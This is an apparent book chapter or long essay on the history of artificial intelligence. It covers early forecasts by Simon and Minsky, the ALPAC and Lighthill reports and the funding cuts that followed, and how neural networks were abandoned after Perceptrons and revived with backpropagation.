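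The calculation assumes that checking is possible and takes no time. In October 1941 checking was not possible, because Germany did not decide against a crash programme until eight months later. Even the best spy in Berlin could only have reported that the question was open. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew then. His criticism applies better to the years after 1942, when Germany had decided and the Americans could have tried harder to find out. It also applies better to the winter of 1944, when they knew the answer and almost everyone kept working on the bomb.

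## Early AI predictions and the cuts that followed, 1956–1974

On 14 November 1957, six weeks after Sputnik, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh what computers would be able to do by 1967. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had prepared the talk with Allen Newell of RAND, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). With a colleague, they had written a program that found proofs in mathematical logic, and they knew of others that played decent draughts or elementary chess. They made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints:

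1. A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of such programs.

Artificial intelligence was then a tiny field. The mathematician John McCarthy had organised its founding workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop although its officers were sceptical, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing.

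Other bold forecasts followed. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who was studying the future of AI for a grant-making foundation, traced many of them to their original sources.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be technically capable of any work a man can do |
| I. J. Good, mathematician | 1962 | Machines will bring about an explosive development in science in about 1978 |
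| Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI group | 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" |
| Minsky, as quoted in Life magazine | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person will exist in three to eight years |

Muehlhauser concluded that later writers often exaggerate how extreme these predictions were. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Minsky denied having said what Life printed, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". The chess prediction, however, had a date and a clear test, and it was wrong by thirty years.

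### Did the predictions bring in people and money?

Large sums arrived after the predictions. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky started their project at MIT with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Five years later the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research, which became the field's main funder. The National Research Council reports that Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up groups at Stanford and at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Student numbers at each centre grew rapidly in the first decade of ARPA funding.

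J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first directed the money, did not share Simon's timetable. He wrote in 1960 that people and computers would work in partnership for years before machines could do much alone. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that AI would not be able to do much thinking of military significance by itself until 1980. He supported AI because he thought it would lead to better systems for military command, and he was willing to wait. A funder can therefore pay for a distant goal without believing the most optimistic forecasts, if the work looks useful along the way.

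IBM researchers had helped to launch AI, and some had attended the Dartmouth workshop. But an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field, and the company's interest cooled, although it continued some work on chess and draughts. IBM had access to the same optimistic claims as ARPA, so those claims alone cannot explain why ARPA supported AI more than IBM did.

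Optimism probably did more for recruitment. The mathematician James Lighthill, who surveyed the field for a British research council in 1972, found that people had entered it around 1950 and 1960 "with high hopes". But ARPA funding created many of the posts and student places, and nobody seems to have estimated how many people would have come for the money or the intellectual interest alone.

### Chess as a target

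Both believers and doubters used chess as a test of what AI could do. One player, quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled laughing after reading about the program on which Simon based his forecast, "because I knew too much about chess".

The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He argued that early successes on simple problems did not guarantee success on harder ones. He thought a good chess player sees which part of the board matters, while a program has to count through alternatives. He also pointed out that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and AI researchers publicised the result.

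Dreyfus replied that he had described what programs could do in 1965 and had never said they could not improve. Muehlhauser, who read the paper half a century later, largely took his side. Dreyfus was easy to misrepresent because he sometimes wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. But his criticisms of those methods were mostly right, and the AI community hardly answered them.

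In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Others later joined their side of the bet. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, and collected his winnings. Two years later the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat the reigning world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, and its three main designers received the prize.

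There is little evidence that these challenges drove the programmers. Greenblatt began Mac Hack in November 1966, after Dreyfus had written his paper, so the paper may have provoked him, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. McCarthy had bet Levy £250, but he treated the bet as a forecast. In his reply to Lighthill, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that he would be disappointed to lose but "not extremely surprised". Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, traced his start to 1985, when he was a student at Carnegie Mellon University. He had seen a way to fit on one chip what another team there was spreading over 64.

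Publicity was a stronger incentive for the companies that could afford such machines. Lighthill observed in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) that computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into chess because a spectacular win would help them sell computers. Twenty-five years later, almost every major American newspaper covered Deep Blue's match.

Faster computers also accounted for much of the progress. McCarthy had expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas". Deep Blue relied mainly on examining about 200 million positions a second, a speed unavailable at any price in 1967. Like the Wrights' petrol engine, computers improved largely because of demand from customers who had other uses for them.

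### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and by the mid-1960s they had spent about $20 million on programs to translate it. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had not been persuaded by McCarthy and Minsky at a public discussion in 1961. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

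The committee compared human and machine translation on speed, cost and quality. Readers rated sentences from three human and three machine translations of Russian scientific writing on how intelligible they were and how much of the original meaning they kept. The human translations scored higher on both. In another test, scientists who used raw machine output read more slowly and understood less. Editors could correct the output, but their work cancelled most of the saving. The committee also found no shortage of human translators.

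In November 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It still recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by its immediate value to translators. It also recommended work on aids for human translators and on better ways to measure translation quality.

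Agencies acted on the criticism much more than on the recommendations. Most American translation research stopped, although a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes overstates the cuts when it says the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The US Air Force began using a translation program called Systran in 1970. Some of the research had stopped before the committee met, including one of the largest projects, at Georgetown University, which lost its funding in 1963. Poor results had already disappointed the sponsors, so the report probably hastened and widened an existing decline.

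The committee was right about the programs of 1966, but the effect of the cuts on later progress is less clear. The translation systems that succeeded from about 1990 learned statistical patterns from large collections of translated text. In 1966 few such collections were machine-readable, and computers were too slow to use them. More money for the existing grammar-based programs might have produced little, though a larger research community might have noticed the statistical approach sooner.

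Pierce also doubted speech recognition, but this time the funder overruled him. In a 1969 letter to a scientific journal, he attacked the "untrustworthy engineers" who thought a computer could recognise ordinary continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, recalled that Pierce's committee called it impossible for a computer to understand speech. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding research.

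ARPA's speech programme aimed to build a system that could follow speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words in a quiet room. One system from Carnegie Mellon came close to the targets and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. Some ARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency did not fund the planned second stage. Two Carnegie Mellon students, James and Janet Baker, had meanwhile developed a method based on the probabilities of sounds and word sequences. They worked on it at IBM and later founded Dragon Systems, which released a program in 1997 that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. According to the National Research Council, the product descended directly from the ARPA project.

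Pierce was therefore right that success was not near, though he was wrong if he thought it impossible. Roberts's funding sped up progress, but through an approach that most of the project's researchers were not using, and only after another twenty years of work and faster computers. Translation is a different problem, so the comparison is imperfect, but in both fields Pierce's doubts reduced research only to the extent that funders accepted them.

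### Lighthill's survey of AI

Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI. Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked him for an outsider's view to help the council decide on a growing number of grant applications. Lighthill finished the survey in July 1972 after what he called two months of reading and discussion. He divided the field into three categories:

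- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people in a specific task, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures.
- **B, building robots:** devices and programs that imitate human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing games, without doing a useful job. Lighthill also called this the "bridge" because its supporters hoped it would feed ideas into A and C.
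- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that help psychologists and biologists understand the brain.

He found respectable though disappointing progress in automation and brain research, and he expected both to do best if they stayed close to engineering and biology. He thought robot-building was failing, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject.

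His general explanation for the disappointments was the "combinatorial explosion", the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program has more knowledge to combine. If a program is looking for a ten-step proof and its knowledge allows ten choices at each step, it has 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, sequences to try. If more knowledge gives it twenty choices at each step, it has 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion. Doubling the choices makes the search 1,024 times longer, so even a computer a thousand times faster would take about as long as before. By this reasoning, a program that worked well with toy blocks on a table would fail in an ordinary room.

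Programmers can avoid the explosion with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that picks out promising choices. If a rule leaves only two choices at each of ten steps, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, sequences to try. Lighthill accepted that such rules worked, but he considered them a setback for AI because people had to supply the knowledge in them. He wrote that the intelligence in a chess program was that of its programmers.

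McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that heuristics were usually meant to reduce it. He considered how to represent human knowledge in a program one of the field's main research problems, so he did not see the need for such knowledge as a sign of failure. He also rejected the three categories because they left out what he regarded as AI's main scientific aim, the study of problem solving in general, whether by people or machines. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, made a similar objection in comments published with the survey. He argued that the B should stand for basic research, which both automation and brain research would need.

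McCarthy also conceded that some researchers had briefly been over-optimistic about general rules for proving theorems, and that others had published predictions with specific dates based on methods that turned out not to be general. He wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

Later events supported parts of both positions. Lighthill doubted that anyone in the twentieth century would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. But he also called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" while the ARPA project that led to Dragon's product was in its second year. He showed that blind search would fail, but he could not show how long people would take to find something better.

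### Edinburgh and the research council

Edinburgh University had the most to lose. Michie's department was one of Britain's two main centres for AI, along with Sussex, and he wanted an expensive American computer. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, the department was already in trouble. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who handled much of the administration, left in 1970. The remaining staff quarrelled over who should take on his duties and who could use the computers, and the university considered splitting the department.

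The council published the survey in early 1973 with replies from several scientists. Michie defended his work and asked for more money. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who valued AI mainly as a way to study the mind, largely agreed with Lighthill, and moved to Sussex in 1974. Eleven American researchers sent Flowers a joint letter about the survey. Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, and according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. The academic establishment lacked confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a new review in 1982 prepared the way for AI's inclusion in the Alvey Programme, a government computing initiative.

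Lighthill's pessimism may not have been the only cause of the cut. The historian Jon Agar examined Lighthill's papers and found that the research council had given him a preliminary steer, although it presented the report as independent. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) also argues that Lighthill's criticism followed from his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Bushell adds that the council was already worried about poor results and the cost of American computers.

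The council already had doubts when it commissioned the survey, and it chose an author whose views on research were well known. The survey may have made an unpopular decision easier to defend, and it clearly spread the council's doubts to others. But given its doubts, the council might have cut Edinburgh's funding even without the survey. Agar's finding does not mean that Lighthill was insincere or that the steer decided his conclusions.

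In a 1982 letter to the council, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had let AI flourish at Edinburgh while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He had an obvious interest in believing this. But that same year two reviewers, one of whom had broadly agreed with his report in 1973, recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the university had been short of both.

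### Did the reports cause the first AI winter?

The usual account of the first AI winter describes American machine translation and British basic research fairly well, with the reservations above. It fits the rest of American AI much less well, and most of the funding was American. In that account, ALPAC and Lighthill exposed the false promises of the 1960s, governments withdrew their money, and the winter began in about 1973.

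The largest change there had a separate cause, the Mansfield Amendment. Congress passed it in November 1969, during the Vietnam War, when many Americans objected to the military's influence over universities. It allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if the research had a "direct and apparent" relationship to a military function. Military support for some basic research fell quickly, and other programmes moved to the civilian National Science Foundation. The amendment applied to all the sciences and did not address whether thinking machines were possible, so AI researchers would have had to justify their work in military terms even if every prediction had come true.

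ARPA had also begun to manage AI more tightly. Roberts, who took over its computing office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line, which made it easier for officials and Congress to question. Researchers had to write more interim reports and promise more tangible results, and their main loss was the freedom to choose their own problems. Yet the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the National Research Council.

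Lighthill's report had some influence in the United States. It prompted the Defense Department to set up a panel to assess ARPA's programme, and afterwards the agency moved money from robotics to projects with a military purpose. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey, suffered most. The report's influence is disputed, however, and Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, maintained that it "didn't affect this country".

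Accounts of the mood in the mid-1970s, when the AI winter is usually said to have been at its worst, conflict as well. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. He didn't notice the discouragement there until he joined as a graduate student a few years later. It came from the failure of methods that had worked in simple demonstrations to solve larger problems. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" in which the promise of applications kept up overall funding.

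Some of the disagreement comes from people counting different things. A robotics researcher at Stanford Research Institute, a linguist working on translation and a programmer building a medical adviser had very different experiences in 1974. Neural network research had its own decline, which many people blame on a critical book published in 1969. Funding for American AI mostly moved within the field rather than leaving it, going to narrower programs that contained a great deal of expert knowledge. Lighthill had recommended something similar, but researchers were also finding for themselves that general methods did not work well.

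### How good was the record of predictions?

By the early 1970s most of the field was more cautious than its famous quotations suggest. In 1972 Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. Very few can have expected such a machine by the end of the 1970s, although about three-fifths had proved too optimistic by 2022.

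Attempts to measure the whole record of AI predictions have had problems. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. They also reported that experts' predictions resembled non-experts', which seemed to show that AI researchers had no special insight.

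That second finding rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and some people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by group, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who choose to work on a goal tend to think it is closer than others do. They may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic, or become optimistic while doing it.

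The predictions are also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or one interviewer's correspondents in 2011–12. Most early AI papers gave no timetable at all, and a researcher who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, did express doubts, suggesting in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a new type of computer.

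Muehlhauser asked whether a careful outsider could have known at the time to doubt the predictions. He thought that he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after a few hours with them, but that with more than 40 hours of study he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He could not be sure, because he already knew how the next fifty years had turned out when he read Dreyfus. He did not study how funding responded to the predictions.

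## Neural networks abandoned and revived, 1958–2012

A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. Most AI researchers of the 1960s preferred symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks. Many people believe it stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade. Neural networks eventually overtook symbolic AI, and today's large language models are neural networks. If the book did stop the research, an expert judgement about feasibility delayed a technology that worked.

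For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Olazaran interviewed many of the researchers and two of the officials who had funded them. According to their accounts, much of the field's decline came before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

### What a perceptron computes

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published his first papers on the perceptron in 1958. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. An operator trains the unit by showing it examples. If it wrongly outputs 0, the learning rule raises the weights of the inputs that were on, and if it wrongly outputs 1, the rule lowers them. Rosenblatt showed that after a finite number of corrections, this rule always finds weights that give the right answer for every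 example, if any exist.

For some simple tasks they do not. The best-known example is "exclusive-or", where the unit should answer 1 if either of two inputs is on, but not if both are. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The four cases require the following:

- Both inputs off, answer 0: the total is 0, so *t* must be at least 0.
- Only the first on, answer 1: *a* must be greater than *t*.
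- Only the second on, answer 1: *b* must be greater than *t*.
- Both on, answer 0: *a* + *b* must be no greater than *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t* and the fourth condition fails. Training therefore cannot find values of *a*, *b* and *t* that meet all four conditions.

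A second layer solves the problem by adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
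| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A person chose the weights here. Rosenblatt's rule could not have found them, because it corrects only units whose correct output is known, and the training examples don't specify one for the hidden unit.

Researchers knew all this long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer. He noted that several layers could compute any such function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between.

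### Publicity and its critics

The US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the perceptron, announced it at a press conference in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly classified a square as being on the left or right of its field of view in 97 out of 100 trials. It compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognize that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape.

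Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Marshall Yovits, who managed Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, told Olazaran that the office had welcomed the coverage because it needed public support. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. The ones he found most baffling included telling a figure from its background, which Minsky and Papert later made central to their case.

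Minsky had built a network of 40 artificial neurons in the early 1950s but had lost faith in the approach. He and Rosenblatt, who had attended the same high school, argued at conferences for years. Papert joined Minsky at MIT in 1963, and the two set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. Concern about research funding was one of their motives. Minsky recalled that by 1965 network researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" and said he and Minsky had thought funding and research energy were being wasted.

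### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert studied a two-stage machine like Rosenblatt's. In his Mark I, 400 light sensors fed 512 intermediate units, each of which could take input from up to 40 sensors. These connections were fixed, and training changed only the connections from the intermediate units to the eight outputs. Minsky and Papert asked how many points an intermediate unit would need to take input from for the machine to do a given task.

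Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one unit sees every point. The Mark I had 400 sensors but only 40 connections per unit, so it could never have done this. To tell whether a figure is in one connected piece, a perceptron needs units that see more and more points, without limit, as the image gets larger. For an image of 100 by 100 points, each unit would need to see many hundreds.

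One of their proofs resembles the exclusive-or argument. It assumes that each unit takes input from only a small area, so no unit covers both ends of a long figure. The proof compares four versions of a figure, with neither end altered, only the left, only the right, or both. The figure is in one piece only when exactly one end is altered. Altering either end alone must therefore raise the machine's total enough to change its output from "not connected" to "connected". Altering both ends raises the total further, so the machine outputs "connected" even though the figure is in two pieces.

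These results are correct, but they apply to machines with one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about training several layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile", and called testing that judgement an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine had only been a first step. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, so he did not count that failure against a model of human perception.

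Many readers mistook the judgement for part of the proof. Papert complained that AI researchers had used the book as evidence that neural networks were bad in general, although more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. Minsky had been less apologetic in 1981, when he said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". In 1994 he compared it to an imaginary book of spells in horror fiction, "often cited but never read". *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) opens with that remark.

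### When the decline happened

Three American groups led the research on neural networks in the early 1960s, and two of them had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried repeatedly and failed to train two layers at once. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it," he told Olazaran. By about 1965 he was turning to other problems, where his work produced a good deal of progress. His learning rule for a single layer worked well in antennas, and engineers later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

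The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up on neural networks in 1965–66. Its leader, Charles Rosen, said money was running out and improvements were getting harder. Nils Nilsson thought they had gone about as far as they could. They hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them symbolic programming and proposed the robot that became Shakey. It took them up to two years to persuade ARPA, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

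Minsky's campaign may have contributed to this. His arguments had circulated since the late 1950s, and he had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute. When Nilsson applied to work there in 1961, a researcher warned him that joining the neural network group could damage his reputation, according to a recollection in Liu (2024), *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*. He joined anyway. But when he and the others explained why they left, they talked mostly about being unable to train more than one layer.

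Only Rosenblatt's group carried on. Marvin Denicoff, who also managed research funding at ONR, said the office's grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. MIT's Project MAC spent roughly $770,000 of ARPA's money on AI each year. Rosenblatt tried and failed to get larger sums from ARPA and the National Science Foundation. Denicoff was certain that this happened well before the book appeared, and he thought Rosenblatt failed because he did not promise practical applications. Rosenblatt had also never received a security clearance, which Yovits attributed to his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War.

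The figures are uncertain. After Rosenblatt drowned in 1971, a Cornell colleague said that a few years earlier he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, which had disappeared because of the Mansfield Amendment. That total may have included money for his other projects, such as experiments on memory in rats. The amendment can explain only the last part of the decline in his funding, because Congress did not pass it until November 1969.

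### Why the verdict lasted

Olazaran argues that the evidence alone did not settle the matter. Supporters of neural networks could in principle have kept answering their critics indefinitely, but they lacked allies. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI, whose main centres also had the best access to computers, and by 1969 almost nobody was left with the money and staff to reply. In a later article, Olazaran wrote that the rise of symbolic AI, with its own authorities and its own way of allocating resources, led to the official view that neural networks had to be abandoned.

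He belongs to a school of sociology that assumes evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute, so he was bound to find a social cause. His own interviews support a more ordinary explanation for the departures of the mid-1960s. Able people had tried for years to solve a technical problem without success, and they had better work to do.

His argument is much stronger as an explanation of what followed. The failure to find a training method in 1965 justified a pause, but not the belief in 1975 that none existed. By then few people were looking for one. In 1976 Newell and Simon cited the absence of specific competing theories as the main negative evidence in favour of the symbolic approach, but such theories were scarce partly because hardly anyone was funding them. A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Biggs's account, requires this kind of misreading.

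### Could it have worked sooner?

People often blame the misreading for a long delay. *Chapter 9* of an online course on neural networks says it set progress back by over a decade. That would be true only if more effort in the 1970s could have produced the missing training method and the computers of the time could have made use of it.

Most of the method was already in print. Control engineers had used similar mathematics since the 1950s. According to *Chapter 3* of the same course, Shun'ichi Amari proposed a way to train networks with several layers in 1967, but he published it in Japanese and few people in the West noticed. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying calculation in a master's thesis.

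Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out in the early 1970s how to pass error signals backwards through a neural network. He took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By Werbos's account, Minsky told him it was not promising. Werbos's thesis committee was also doubtful, so he applied the method to forecasting instead. He ran out of money and, as he recalled in an interview that Liu quotes, got the shakes from poor nutrition. He did not publish the method for neural networks until 1982. Most of this story comes from Werbos, but Minsky confirmed to Olazaran that he had known of the idea and had thought it trivial and impractical, and the computers of 1970 perhaps too slow and expensive.

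Liu has tried to test that last claim with TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned to play backgammon almost as well as the best humans. Liu estimates that training it took about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations, and concludes that $10,000 worth of 1970 hardware could have done it in about a day.

The conclusion is wrong. Liu assumes that in 1970 a dollar bought a million operations per second. At that price $10,000 would buy 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, and the training would take 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour, rather than a day. The assumed price is also far too low. The Control Data 7600, the fastest computer on the market in 1970, cost about $5 million and managed around ten million operations per second on real programs. The training would have taken 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or 23 days, on the whole machine,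 and about 32 years on a $10,000 share of it.

The corrected figure still leaves some room for Liu's argument. If the cost of the Control Data machine is spread over five years, 23 days of its time comes to about $63,000. That is more than a typical ONR grant but less than a tenth of what Project MAC spent on AI each year. A group with ARPA's support could have afforded one such run. But researchers seldom find a good design on the first try, and ten runs would have used up most of a year's AI budget at MIT.

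Special hardware might have been faster. Liu suggests a machine with 10,000 weights stored in magnetic cores, all updated 10,000 times a second. At 10<sup>8</sup> operations per second, it would have finished the training in a little over two days. Rosenblatt did build a machine with 12,000 such weights, called Tobermory, to recognise speech. It filled a room and took from 1961 to 1967 to build, by which time an ordinary computer could simulate a perceptron faster. Nobody had designed circuits to carry errors backwards through such a machine.

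Memory was another obstacle. A payroll program applies a few instructions to one employee's record after another, so it needs little of the expensive fast memory. A neural network uses all its weights for every answer. A network with 20,000 weights, stored at 32 bits each, needs 80 kilobytes. A large computer of 1970 could hold that much, but the small computers that sold for around $10,000 came with about 8 kilobytes or less.

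TD-Gammon is also a favourable example because it produced its own training data by playing against itself. A network that reads handwriting needs thousands of scanned and labelled examples, and few such collections existed in 1970.

Yovits and Denicoff, who had controlled the funding, doubted that more money would have helped. Yovits thought a large perceptron would have been pointless. Denicoff believed that any research programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years, and he had often heard researchers say they needed just one more year. Both men were defending their own decisions, but Yovits was probably right about bigger versions of the existing machine, because adding units could not make up for the lack of a training method.

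Modest funding for people working on the training method might have done more. Several people came close to it on their own, with little or no encouragement. With support for Werbos and a few others, backpropagation might have become widely known in the mid-1970s instead of the mid-1980s. Despite the TD-Gammon estimate, Liu doubts that anyone could have done much with it at the time. Small systems for tasks such as reading printed digits seem to have been possible, but not anything like the networks of 2012.

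### The revival of the 1980s

A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg in Boston, continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s. Interest grew after 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield described a network that works as a memory. Each state of the network has a number, which Hopfield called its energy, and a unit switches only if that does not raise the energy. The network therefore settles into a low point, and if the low points are stored patterns, it can recover a whole pattern from a damaged part. Liu notes that Rosenblatt had sketched a similar network in 1960 and that Kaoru Nakano had published one in 1971. But Hopfield was an established physicist who explained the idea in terms that other physicists already used.

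Hopfield's network did not solve the problem of training hidden units. Backpropagation did, for practical purposes. It replaces the sudden jump between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the answer. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run an example through the network and record how active each unit is.
2. Compare the output with the right answer to get an error for each output unit.
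3. Work out each hidden unit's share of the error. For every output unit it feeds, multiply that unit's error signal by the connecting weight, add up the results, and multiply by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Widrow's units had sharp thresholds, which have no useful slope, so he could not have used this method without changing them.

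Even Geoffrey Hinton, who became the best-known advocate of neural networks, resisted backpropagation for several years. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a method he had developed with colleagues. When David Rumelhart, a psychologist in California, proposed backpropagation to him, Hinton replied that hidden units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn different things. Starting with random weights solves this problem. He also expected training to get stuck at a point where every small change increased the error, even though a much better solution existed elsewhere. After the Boltzmann machine disappointed him, he tried backpropagation and decided from the weights that it had failed, but then noticed that the error was zero.

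In 1986, a group of psychologists and computer scientists published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which included a chapter on the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had added at a late stage. Olazaran considers this the last push in reopening the dispute, as *Perceptrons* had been in closing it. Opinion changed fast. Papert recalled that at a planning meeting in late 1985, he would not have believed neural networks were about to become the main talking point in AI.

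Papert was unimpressed by the results. The book's exclusive-or network needed 2,232 training steps, 558 for each of the four cases. Papert said anyone could have run such tiny experiments years earlier, and he and Minsky warned that such methods tend to fail on larger problems. They had no proof of that either, and the only way to find out was to build larger networks.

### A second decline, and the groups that stayed

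For about twenty years, larger networks provided little evidence that Minsky and Papert were wrong. They worked well on some tasks, but they were slow to train, and networks with many layers often learned worse than those with two or three. From the mid-1990s many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. These were easier to use, had a clearer theory, and often did as well or better on the small data sets of the time.

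In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, who had developed support vector machines at Bell Laboratories, bet his manager Larry Jackel a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of the day. In 2000 the organisers of the main neural network conference observed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Patrice Simard and two colleagues recalled this in a 2003 paper showing that neural networks were still the best at reading handwritten digits.

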